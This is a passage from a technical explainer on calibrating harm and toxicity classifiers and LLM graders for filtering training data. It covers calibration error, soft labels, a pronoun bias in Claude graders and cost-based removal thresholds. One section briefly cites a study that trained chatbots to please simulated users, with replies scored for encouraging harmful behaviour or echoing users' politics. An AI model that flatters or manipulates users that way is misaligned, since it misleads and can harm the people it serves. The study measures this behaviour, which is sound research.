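| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the third column against the fourth. A perfectly calibrated score gives points on the diagonal. Here all the points lie below the diagonal, so the scores are too high.

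Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of documents in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score − share harmful|

N is the number of documents in the sample, n_b is the number in group b, and the sum runs over the groups. For this sample, ECE is (21 + 24 + 24 + 18 + 8) / 1,000, or 9.5%. For models with several classes, researchers usually calculate ECE from the model's confidence in its chosen class instead, but the arithmetic is the same.

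ECE can be low even when scores near the threshold are badly calibrated. If the developer added 99,000 harmless recipes with a score of 0 to this sample, ECE would fall from 9.5% to about 0.1%, but a document with a score of 0.7 would still have only a 40% chance of being harmful. For a filter, the gap in the groups around the threshold is more informative than the average over all documents.

A score can also be well calibrated but useless. In the invented sample, 94 of the 1,000 documents are harmful. A classifier that gave every document a score of 0.094 would have an ECE of zero, but it could not separate harmful documents from harmless ones.

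The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a score and the 0-or-1 label, reflects both calibration and separation, but it should be compared with a baseline. Vidgen and colleagues report that recalibration cut Perspective's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.06 on held-out tweets. If 7% of those tweets were toxic, giving every tweet a score of 0.07 would have produced a Brier score of 0.065. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from lowering the scores overall. Perspective did rank the tweets well, giving the toxic tweet a higher score in about 90% of pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic tweet.

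The number of labels near the threshold limits the precision of these checks. With 40 documents in the top group, the 95% interval for its share of harmful documents is roughly 0.56 to 0.84. A random sample of web text would contain very few high-scoring documents, so Vidgen and colleagues sampled evenly across the scale. Their calibration curve was least certain between about 0.5 and 0.8, where raters disagreed most, and they suggest focusing further labelling there. To calculate ECE or prevalence for the whole collection from an evenly spread sample, a developer must weight each score group by its share of the collection.

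### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Once a developer knows how far the scores are off, a simple correction can often repair them without retraining the classifier. Temperature scaling changes how extreme the scores are. For a yes-or-no classifier, it converts the score s to log-odds, divides by a number T called the temperature, and converts back:

z = log(s / (1 − s)), new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

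A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2. Dividing the log-odds by T = 2 gives 1.1, which is a new score of 0.75. Dividing them by T = 0.5 gives 4.4, which is a new score of 0.99. The developer chooses the T that makes the new scores best fit the labels of a separate sample.

Temperature scaling never changes a score of 0.5, because the log-odds of 0.5 are zero. It therefore cannot fix the invented sample, where only 20% of documents with a score of 0.5 are harmful. It also cannot correct for a difference in prevalence, which requires adding the same amount to every document's log-odds. Platt scaling can do this because it fits an added constant as well as a multiplier. Platt scaling seems the better default for harm filters, because prevalence almost always differs between collections.

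Isotonic regression sorts the documents by score and finds the non-decreasing step function with the lowest Brier score, without assuming any particular curve. Suppose six documents, in order of rising score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third label is higher than the fourth, so the method averages them, which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Vidgen and colleagues report that Jigsaw used this method for Perspective.

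Six labels are too few, because the method would give every document like the last two a 100% probability of being harmful based on only two labels. A smoother curve is safer with small samples. Vidgen and colleagues fitted one that also showed the uncertainty at each score, and its results were similar to those of isotonic regression.

None of these methods improves the ranking of documents, because temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier keep their order, and isotonic regression can only create ties. A filter that removes the highest-scoring 5% will therefore remove the same documents before and after calibration, apart from ties. Calibration does let a developer add up scores. Fifty documents with a calibrated score of 0.2 should include about ten harmful ones, and the average calibrated score of the removed documents is an estimate of the filter's precision.

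### Why majority labels misstate intermediate cases

Calibration makes a score match the labels, so the result depends on which labels the developer uses. Suppose 60% of people would call each text in a group toxic. If a very large panel voted on every text, the majority label would always be "toxic", and a score calibrated to those labels would be 1, even though the probability that a randomly chosen person would call one of these texts toxic is 0.6.

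With smaller panels, the calibrated score depends on panel size, and adding raters moves it away from 0.5 even though opinion has not changed. By the earlier binomial calculations, going from five raters to fifteen would raise the score from 0.68 to 0.79 for texts that 60% of people would call toxic, and lower it from 0.32 to 0.21 for texts that 40% would call toxic.

Majority labels suit a developer whose policy is to remove whatever most people would call toxic. The resulting score is not the share of people who object, so a score near 1 does not mean that nobody would defend the text.

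*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with an artificial dataset of three clusters of points. All raters agree about the two outer clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of raters choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label is always the first. Tao and colleagues trained a small neural network and then applied temperature scaling, using majority labels for both steps.

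The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the model more confident. Calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the distribution of raters' answers. If the clusters were equally large, a model fully confident in the majority label would be 30 percentage points too confident on a third of the points, for an average error of 10%. The measured 9.64% is close to that, and most of it came from the middle cluster.

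Platt scaling gave almost the same result, with errors of 0.68% and 9.70%, so the problem comes from the labels rather than from temperature scaling. A developer who checks only against majority labels would see an improvement with either method.

### Fitting to the raters' votes

The remedy is to fit the same corrections to the vote distribution with a proper scoring rule. This is a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the predicted probability equals the true one. One example is log loss, where v is the vote share and s is the score:

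Loss = −[v log(s) + (1 − v) log(1 − s)]

For a text with a vote share of 0.6, the loss is 0.67 at a score of 0.6 and 0.98 at a score of 0.9. If the developer replaces the vote share with a majority label of 1, the loss is 0.51 at 0.6 and 0.11 at 0.9, and it keeps falling as the score approaches 1. The scoring rule is still proper, but it now rewards predicting the majority label.

The Brier score is also proper, but the average absolute difference between the score and each rater's answer is not. For this text, that average is 0.6 × (1 − s) + 0.4 × s, which is lowest at s = 1. A developer who minimised it would therefore score the text 1 rather than 0.6, even with every rater's vote available.

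Tao and colleagues tested this remedy on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each, and ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each for whether one sentence follows from the other (natural language inference). The table shows calibration error against the raters' answers for two models on each dataset.

| Dataset and model | Uncalibrated | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to all votes | Fitted to one rating per item |
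|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% | 0.81% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% | 3.20% |

All the fitted columns use temperature scaling. Unlike in the artificial example, fitting to majority labels reduced the error for all four models, because they started out far too confident. Fitting to votes reduced it much further. A more flexible method with many more parameters did not make up for the wrong labels. When fitted to majority labels, it did worse than temperature scaling for all four models.

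The last column shows that one randomly drawn rating per item can be enough. If 60% of people would call each of 1,000 texts toxic, about 600 of the ratings will be "toxic", and the best single score to give all these texts is again about 0.6. Errors in individual ratings average out because temperature scaling estimates only one number from thousands of items.

For calibration, a fixed number of ratings may be better spread over more texts than concentrated on fewer texts with more raters each. Suppose texts with the same score have vote shares that average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Five ratings on each of 1,000 texts estimate that average with a standard error of 0.009, while one rating on each of 5,000 texts reduces the standard error to 0.007.

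The single rating for each text must come from a randomly chosen rater, which rules out data like AIMS, where each student labelled texts from a different range of classifier scores. A developer who wants to know which texts people disagree about, or how reliable the raters are, still needs several ratings of each text in part of the sample.

Tao and colleagues also propose a method for developers who have only majority labels. It softens each label by the model's average uncertainty, so a label of 1 might become 0.9. On ChaosNLI, the method cut RoBERTa-Large's error from 10.55% to 4.16%. But it assumes that the model's uncertainty roughly matches the raters' disagreement, which would be false for a toxicity classifier that gives confident scores to sarcastic text that raters disagree about.

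None of these tests involved toxicity. Besides the photographs and sentence pairs, Tao and colleagues used two sets of skin images with simulated raters. The argument for fitting to votes does not depend on the subject, so it should also apply to toxicity, but the size of the benefit may differ. Toxic texts are rare in most collections, and a classifier that cannot distinguish texts people disagree about from texts they agree on will give both the same score. Calibration can correct the average for that score but cannot separate the two groups.

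### Soft labels for hate speech

Training the classifier on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who voted toxic, might help it recognise disputed texts. A text with three toxic votes out of five gets a target of 0.6 instead of 1.

*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) compared majority labels with soft labels for hate speech. The study combined two datasets with up to five ratings per text and trained the same language model on about 42,000 texts, once with each type of label. Soft labels gave slightly better calibration and similar F1, but the model was not reliably less confident on texts that the raters had disagreed about.

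Khurana and colleagues suggest that so few ratings per text may not be enough to learn the distribution of opinion. They made their soft labels by passing the votes through a softmax, a function that turns numbers into probabilities, so the labels were not exact vote shares. If they applied it to raw counts, a two-to-one vote and a three-to-two vote would both become 0.73, although the majority's shares are 0.67 and 0.60.

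A later method, Crowd-Calibrator, estimates raters' opinions separately from the main classifier. For hate speech, it uses small models, each trained to imitate one rater who had labelled more than 2,000 texts in other datasets. Together, these models predict how a crowd would vote on a new text. If the main classifier's probabilities are too far from that prediction, the system abstains instead of giving a label.

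Crowd-Calibrator abstained about as well as existing methods on hate speech and better on language inference. The language inference data had 100 ratings per text, so the crowd model could learn from actual vote distributions. For hate speech, it had to combine simulations of a few raters. The difference in results suggests that better rating data would help, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

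DICES-350, in which 123 people judged each of 350 chatbot conversations, could be used for a more direct test on harmful text. A researcher could fit a correction to single ratings from some of the conversations and compare the corrected scores with the full vote shares for the rest. The result would be imprecise with so few conversations, but with 123 votes on each, the researcher could check whether the corrected scores are right for the disputed ones.

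## Using large language models to grade harmfulness

Training or calibrating a classifier takes thousands of labels, and an LLM grader can supply them much more cheaply than human raters. However, the grades can depend on the developer's choice of model, prompt and scale.

### LLM grades and human averages

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models as toxicity graders. They had Grok 4.1, another language model, write short sentences at five levels of toxicity and left out the most toxic ones to protect the raters. Fifteen people rated each remaining sentence from 1 (not at all toxic) to 7 (very toxic). The reliability of their ratings (alpha) was 0.68. The test used 521 sentences, and another 79 served as examples in the prompts.

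Each grader combined one of the ten models, one of three prompts and one of four scales, which makes 120 graders. The shortest prompt gave little more than the task and the scale, while the longest described each level and included many examples. The scales ran from 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every score to the 1-to-7 range. The table also includes two classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify.

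| Grader | Average bias, ignoring its sign | Average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 LLM graders | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| LLM graders with the shortest prompt | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| LLM graders with the longest prompt | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Detoxify | 1.03 | 1.31 |

Bias is the grader's average score minus the human average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A grader that scores half the sentences one point too high and the other half one point too low has no bias, but its average error per sentence is one point. The error per sentence matters more for a filter, because a filter decides on each document separately. Perspective's bias is about five times that of the LLM graders, but its error per sentence is only 1.6 times theirs.

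Even this comparison is unfair to the classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled Perspective's 0-to-1 score to the 1-to-7 range as if it measured severity. A mild insult that scores 0.9 becomes a 6.4, although people would rate its severity at perhaps 3. A politely worded stereotype that scores 0.2 becomes a 2.2, although people might rate it 4. A fairer test would first use the 79 spare sentences to calibrate the classifier scores to human ratings, which would remove most of the bias.

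The sentences also differ from the text that a filter has to process. A model wrote them at a stated level of toxicity, so they probably signal that level more clearly than web pages do, and other language models may be good at recognising it. The missing top level contains the kind of text that is most important for a filter to catch, although such text is probably also the easiest to grade.

The published errors are averages over all the sentences, so they don't show how large the errors are on intermediate ones. An average of 0.61 could mean an error of 0.61 everywhere, or an error of 0.2 on the clearest half of the sentences and about 1.0 on the rest. The second pattern would be much worse for a filter with a threshold of 4. Vaugrante and Hagendorff have released their benchmark, so a developer can run a grader on it and calculate the error at each level of toxicity.

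### The choice of scale

Changing only the scale moved a grader's bias by up to 0.93 points. Most of this effect came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the graders rated sentences 0.31 points too high on average. Without this scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that graders read zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. If a grader gives a harmless sentence 0 when it should give −3, the conversion turns that score into a 4, while people would rate the sentence 1. Making this error on one sentence in ten would raise the average by 0.3 points. Longer prompts that explained the numbers reduced the problem.

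Among the other scales, the finer ones had slightly smaller errors. The average error was 0.61 points on the 1-to-7 scale, 0.56 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.54 on the 0-to-100 scale.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead recommend a scale from 0 to 5. They had twelve graduate students and six language models rate 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. Only 25 items concerned toxicity, all from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hateful and harmless statements. The table compares the average human and model ratings using the intraclass correlation (ICC). Like interval alpha, the ICC is lower when two sets of scores differ in level or order.

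| Scale | ICC, all 150 items | ICC, 25 toxicity items | Average error on toxicity, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.832 | 14.7% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 15.2% |

Rounding explains much of the conflict between the two studies. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for whole numbers on the 1-to-7 scale, but the average of fifteen human ratings is usually a fraction. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. If errors on the 0-to-100 scale are roughly normal and average 0.54 points, rounding each score to a whole point on the 1-to-7 scale would raise the average error to about 0.59, close to the measured 0.61. For Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ratings of sentiment (how positive or negative a sentence is), the same calculation gives an error of 0.40, and the measured error was 0.41.

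Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared every grader with the same 1-to-7 human ratings, so only the model's scale changed. In the other study, the students switched scales too, which may account for some of the differences between scales. The students' averages were least reliable on the 0-to-10 scale, where the models' averages were most reliable. A developer who already has human ratings and only needs a scale for the LLM therefore learns little from that study's poor result for 0 to 10.

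The differences between scales are also small compared with other variation. Li and colleagues repeated part of the test at several sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. On the 0-to-100 scale, the ICC between Google's Gemini and the students was 0.704 at one temperature and 0.784 at the next, a larger difference than any between scales in the table. Across all of ToxiGen, each model's scores on the three scales agreed closely, with an average ICC of 0.949.

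For toxicity, neither study gives a strong reason to prefer a 0–5 scale to a 0–100 scale. A developer should allow decimals if the scale is short, describe the levels in words, and avoid a scale centred on zero. Using one scale for the whole collection also makes sense, because even a small shift in scores can move documents across a threshold.

### The choice of model, and averaging several

With the −3 to 3 scale excluded, changing the model shifted the bias by 0.15 points on average, while changing the prompt shifted it by 0.13 and changing the scale by 0.07. No model was best for every combination of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten in four combinations but ninth in two others.

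Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend averaging the scores of two or three models. Groups of three graders with different models had 35% less bias than single graders, but the graders in these groups could also differ in prompt and scale. When all three used the same prompt and scale, the reduction was 19%. Most of the benefit came from adding the second grader, and using more than three made little further difference.

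As with human raters, averaging does not remove errors that the models share. The 120 graders agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.96, but with the human averages at only 0.91 to 0.94, depending on the prompt. Some of that gap comes from noise in the human averages, and the rest probably comes from shared errors.

### Repeating the same grading

LLM graders can give different answers to the same prompt, because models usually generate text partly at random. To check for this, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for chatbots that handle both images and text, had an LLM score the same outputs three times. The average scores barely changed for most of the chatbots.

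Stable averages can hide many changes in individual labels. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an LLM judged the general quality of chatbot responses. An unchanged rerun moved the overall score by only about one point, even though the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts, because the changes largely cancelled out. A developer filtering documents therefore needs to know how many individual labels change, especially near the threshold.

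Toxicity labels may be more repeatable. Yue had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 Civil Comments texts twice, and 2.4% of the labels changed (kappa = 0.93). Haiku labeled about 22% of the comments toxic, so roughly one in twenty of the comments flagged in the first run was not flagged in the second.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which presents a software library for testing LLM graders, found that minor reformatting and paraphrasing of the prompt could affect the results, and that no configuration was reliable on every test. Changing the model can affect grades even more. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that safety graders were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with each other. They agreed most on visible features, such as whether a chatbot had refused a request, and poorly on cultural sensitivity.

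Five runs of one model are a poor substitute for five raters, because averaging the runs reduces the random variation between them but not the bias they share.

### Haiku's bias against "you"

Haiku's labels for Civil Comments clearly show repeatable bias. Yue asked Haiku the same four-level question the original raters had answered and collected labels for 1.25 million comments. The crowd's majority label was toxic for 7.6% of these comments. The table shows how often different labellers flagged comments that the crowd considered non-toxic. In the table, "you" includes related words such as "your" and "yourself".

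| Labeller | Non-toxic comments without "you" | Non-toxic comments with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

For the human row, Yue compared one randomly chosen rater per comment with the majority of that comment's other raters. Detoxify's threshold was set so that the classifier flagged as many comments as the crowd did.

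Comments that address someone may actually be ruder, so Yue also changed the pronouns. In clearly non-toxic replies from deeper in a thread, replacing "you" with "they" lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replacing "they" with "you" in similar comments that had no "you" raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%. The pronoun itself therefore affects the label.

Some of the extra flags seem reasonable. For example, Haiku flagged a comment telling another user that they must have eaten lead paint chips as a child, although no rater called it toxic. Haiku stopped flagging the comment when "you" was changed to "they". An insult aimed at the reader is more likely to drive that reader away than one aimed at somebody else. However, nobody rated the edited comments, so it is unclear whether people would also find them milder.

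But insults that the raters missed are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or as a subtype such as insult, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without "you" and 42.9% of those that used it four or more times. All seven language models in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often, and Haiku also did so on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most turns address the other party, "you" did not affect how often Haiku wrongly flagged a turn.

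The bias can create a false trend. Of non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain "you", compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's.

Two obvious fixes to the prompt made the false trend worse. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased the error in the slope by 0.26 points per level, and letting Haiku reason at length before answering increased the error by 0.83. Showing Haiku the previous comment did not help.

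### Why kappa misses the bias

Kappa depends on how many errors a grader makes, not on which texts it gets wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and that 300 of the 900 non-toxic comments contain "you". If two graders each correctly flag 80 toxic comments and wrongly flag 90 non-toxic ones, they have the same kappa, whether or not the wrongly flagged comments contain "you".

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on "you" |
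|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Non-toxic comments with "you" flagged, of 300 | 30 | 78 |
| Non-toxic comments without "you" flagged, of 600 | 60 | 12 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The first grader flags 10% of harmless comments, whether or not they contain the word "you". The second flags 26% of harmless comments that contain "you" and 2% of those that don't, so a filter based on its labels would remove far more advice and friendly argument.

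A higher kappa limits such bias more tightly, but the bias can still be large. Yue proves that if a grader has a kappa of 0.9 and flags as many comments as the crowd, its labels could still show any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per reply level to a rise of 1.65.

The same problem affects simple accuracy. In a separate test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had LLMs judge whether answers to difficult questions were correct. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 96.4% and 96.3%, but accepting a wrong answer accounted for 44% of DeepSeek's errors and 79% of Sonnet's.

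A developer can look for such differences by calculating false positive and false negative rates separately for each kind of text, such as forum replies, fiction and medical pages. This only finds biases between the kinds of text that the developer thought to compare.

### What ratings from 0 to 100 change

Yue also asked Haiku and Sonnet to rate comments from 0 to 100, using Perspective's definition of toxicity, and set the threshold so that each model flagged about as many comments as the crowd did. Kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.31 for Haiku and from 0.23 to 0.33 for Sonnet. The graded rating let Yue correct the models' tendency to flag too many comments.

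The bias against "you" remained with the ratings. Haiku had been 4.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with four or more "you"s as one with none, and this rose to 5.1 times. For Sonnet, the ratio rose from 3.1 to 4.3. Raising the threshold reduces false positives in both groups, but it cannot change the ranking, which places comments with "you" too high.

The graded ratings reduced the false trend but did not eliminate it. On the sample of about 60,000 comments, Haiku's slope had been 1.19 points per level too high, and with the ratings it was 0.39 too high. The slope stayed too high at every threshold that flagged between 2% and 30% of the comments. The new prompt changed the definition of toxicity as well as the scale, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the graded answer.

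When Yue compared only comments with the same number of "you"s, most of the false trend disappeared. A developer could therefore calibrate the ratings separately for texts with no, few and many "you"s, if people have labelled enough texts in each group.

### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Correcting a grader's results with its average error rates can make them less accurate. Haiku flags about 65% of toxic comments and 19% of non-toxic ones. If its errors were spread evenly, they would shrink any trend to 65% − 19% = 46% of its true size, so the usual correction divides the measured trend by 0.46. This increases Haiku's false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

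Yue proposes a method called Threadsafe, which has people label a sample of the comments and uses their labels to correct the estimate directly. For the number of toxic comments in a collection, the calculation is

Estimate = Σ pᵢ + Σ (Zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ

The first sum runs over all comments and the second over those that people labelled. Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that people would call comment i toxic, Zᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and πᵢ is the probability that comment i was chosen for labelling.

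Suppose the predictions for 10,000 comments add up to 2,200, and people label a random 500 of the comments, so each πᵢ is 0.05. The predictions for these 500 add up to 110, but people label 38 of them toxic. The difference is −72, and dividing it by 0.05 gives −1,440. The corrected estimate is 2,200 − 1,440 = 760 toxic comments, or 7.6%.

Comments can have different chances of selection. Threadsafe starts with a small pilot sample and fits a model that predicts the human label from the LLM's score, other classifiers' scores and the comment's place in the discussion. It then chooses more comments in four rounds, favouring those that could change the result most and whose labels are hardest to predict. Dividing by πᵢ, the comment's chance of selection, corrects for these unequal chances, so a comment with a 20% chance counts five times and one with a 2% chance counts fifty times.

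The estimate is right on average no matter how badly the LLM grades, but bad grading makes it less precise. In simulated audits with as few as 250 human labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. About 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

The method corrects totals and trends but not individual labels, which is its main limitation for filtering. A developer can use it to estimate how much harmful text a collection contains, but a filter based on Haiku's labels would still remove the same comments. The corrected estimate also misses any harm that the human raters miss.

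### Testing a grader against a held-out rater

People disagree with each other about harmfulness, so an LLM shouldn't be expected to match them perfectly. Requiring the LLM to agree with the human average only as well as two people agree with each other is too easy a test, because an average contains less noise than one person's rating.

In the toxicity ratings from Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the alpha of 0.68 measures agreement between single raters. If it is an interval alpha and the raters are interchangeable, one more person would agree with the average of the fifteen raters at about 0.80. An LLM that reached 0.75 against this average would therefore do worse than one more person, even though 0.75 is higher than 0.68.

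The fair test is to hold out one rater, average the others, and compare both the held-out rater and the LLM with that average. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, ran this test on their harmful exploitation score, HEX. They trained chatbots to please simulated users and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rate how far the replies encouraged harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. The three researchers then rated 150 replies themselves without seeing the model's scores, and held out each rater in turn. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha against the average of the other two raters.

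| Replies | Held-out person | LLM grader |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.807 | 0.786 |
| From a therapy chatbot | 0.723 | 0.680 |
| Advice about starting a harmful habit | 0.796 | 0.640 |
| Answers about politics | 0.767 | 0.844 |

Overall, the LLM did almost as well as a person. It ranked the replies slightly more accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.831, compared with 0.822 for a person. But the overall alphas are higher than most of the separate groups' alphas because pooling the groups widens the spread of scores.

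The result for advice about harmful habits shows why both measures are useful. The LLM's rank correlation was higher than the held-out person's (0.849 versus 0.806), but its alpha was much lower because its scores were too low. Its average was 2.5 after conversion to the human 1-to-5 scale, while the people's was 3.3. If a developer chose a threshold of 3 from the human ratings and applied it to the LLM's converted scores, many replies that people rated above 3 would get through. The developer could correct this by calibrating the scores or choosing the threshold on the LLM's own scale.

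Eshuijs and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two models' scores differed by at most one point on a ten-point scale for 82% of replies. Both models could be too lenient, so this agreement does not settle whether the scores are too low. The human comparison used only fifty replies per group, and its three researchers work together, so they probably agree more than three strangers would, which makes the test harder for the LLM.

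The test gives very different results for other texts. On the synthetic sentences, the LLM graders' alphas of 0.91 to 0.94 are well above the estimated 0.80 for one person. By the same calculation, the graders match the human average about as well as the mean of three to five new raters would. On Civil Comments, the language models had kappas of only 0.10 to 0.33 with the crowd's majority label, while Yue found a kappa of 0.43 between one rater and the majority of the others. A developer should run the test on the kind of text the filter will process, with enough documents near the likely threshold to measure agreement there separately.

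## Setting and testing a filtering threshold

A held-out rater can show whether a grader is good enough to use, but the developer still has to decide which scores lead to removal. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C1 be the cost of removing a harmless document, C2 the cost of keeping a harmful one, and p the calibrated probability that a document is harmful. Removing the document has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × C2. Removal is therefore cheaper when

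p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) attributes this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C2 to C1. If C2 is 20 times C1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. Documents with exactly that probability of being harmful include 20 harmless ones for every harmful one, so a developer can set the ratio by deciding how many harmless documents they would give up to remove one harmful document.

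The rule assumes that every mistake of a given kind is equally harmful. A developer can easily adjust for different types of content by setting a lower threshold for instructions on culturing pathogens than for insults. It is harder to adjust when the harm from one mistake depends on the other mistakes. Removing one of ten thousand similar recipes does almost no harm, but removing all of them would leave a gap in the training data. If a model can learn a dangerous method from a handful of documents, the first few that the filter misses do most of the harm, so the rule understates the benefit of catching nearly all of them.

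### Why the rule needs calibration and a removal budget does not

The rule compares a probability with a cost ratio, so it needs scores that are accurate probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) makes the same point about scores that "merely allow ranking". In the invented sample used earlier to explain calibration, only 2% of the documents in the group with an average score of 0.05 were harmful. A developer who applied the 0.05 threshold to the raw scores would discard 49 harmless documents for each harmful one from this group, not 20.

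If the scores are accurate for one collection but harmful text is rarer in another, the developer can move the threshold instead of correcting every score. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes how to account for changes in both prevalence and the weight given to each kind of error. Suppose the scores come from a half-toxic dataset and the new collection is 1% toxic. The true odds that a document is toxic are then the score's odds divided by 99, and the developer removes the document if they exceed 1 to 20. The score's odds must therefore exceed 99/20, or 4.95, which corresponds to a score of 0.83. If the error weights change later, the developer can recalculate the threshold without retraining the classifier.

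A fixed removal budget, such as the 5% of each language that *Apertus* removes, requires only that the scores rank documents correctly. However, any budget implies a judgment about how much worse it is to keep a harmful document than to remove a harmless one. If the last document removed has a 2% probability of being harmful, the developer is acting as if keeping a harmful document were 49 times as bad as removing a harmless one. If the probability is 30%, the implied ratio is only 2.3. A developer with a budget should therefore still calibrate the scores near the cut to find out what ratio the budget implies.

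Another option is to skip the formula, try many thresholds on a labelled sample, and add up the mistakes at each one, weighted by severity. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* calls this thresholding. It works with uncalibrated scores, but it needs many harmful examples. A random sample of 2,000 documents with 1% prevalence contains about 20, and at a ratio of 20 to 1, each one missed counts as much as 20 false positives. One or two labels could therefore determine which threshold has the lowest total.

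### A corpus of a million documents

Suppose that 1% of a million documents are harmful. A loose threshold catches 90% of the harmful documents and flags 5% of the harmless ones. It removes 9,000 harmful and 49,500 harmless documents, so its precision is 15%. A stricter threshold on the same scores catches 80% of the harmful documents and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table gives the total loss for each option in units of C1.

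| | Keep everything | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 0 | 17,900 | 58,500 |
| Harmful documents left | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | – | 45% | 15% |
| Cost if C2 is 20 times C1 | 200,000 | 49,900 | 69,500 |
| Cost if C2 is 100 times C1 | 1,000,000 | 209,900 | 149,500 |

If missing a harmful document is 20 times as bad as losing a harmless one, the loose threshold is much better than no filter but worse than the strict one. Its precision is 15%, well above the break-even level of about 5%. But moving from the strict threshold to the loose one removes 1,000 more harmful documents and 39,600 more harmless ones, so only 2.5% of the additional removals are harmful. The loose threshold is better than the strict one only if missing a harmful document is more than 39.6 times as bad as losing a harmless one. A developer should look at precision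 among the documents just above the cut, since overall precision can be high even when precision near the cut is low.

### How developers choose a cut

Few developers start from costs. The usual alternatives each contain an assumption about them.

| Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | Scores are calibrated and both mistakes cost the same |
| Maximum F1 | The right cost ratio depends on how good the classifier is |
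| Human flag rate | False positives and false negatives should be equally common |
| High recall | Harmless documents are cheap to lose |
| Results of trained models | The benchmarks measure both the harm and the loss |

#### The default

OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a component for cleaning datasets, by default keeps text with a Perspective score of 0.5 or lower. With the earlier correction for prevalence, a score of 0.5 could mean a 1% probability of toxicity in a collection where toxic text is rare, so this default may remove a lot of harmless text.

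With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 tends to remove too little, because a classifier seldom gives a rare class a probability above one half. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, compared thresholds on 14,569 sentences that experts had labelled for 19 human values, such as security and achievement. At the default threshold of 0.5, their classifier found 39% too few mentions of values. The classifier was weak, with an average F1 of about 0.28, so the shortfall should be smaller for an easier task.

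Dhara and Sheth report 94% accuracy for their Civil Comments classifier, but a classifier that flagged nothing would have been 92% accurate, because only 316 of the 4,000 test comments were toxic. Their classifier missed 120 of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 non-toxic ones.

#### Maximum F1

Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

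F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

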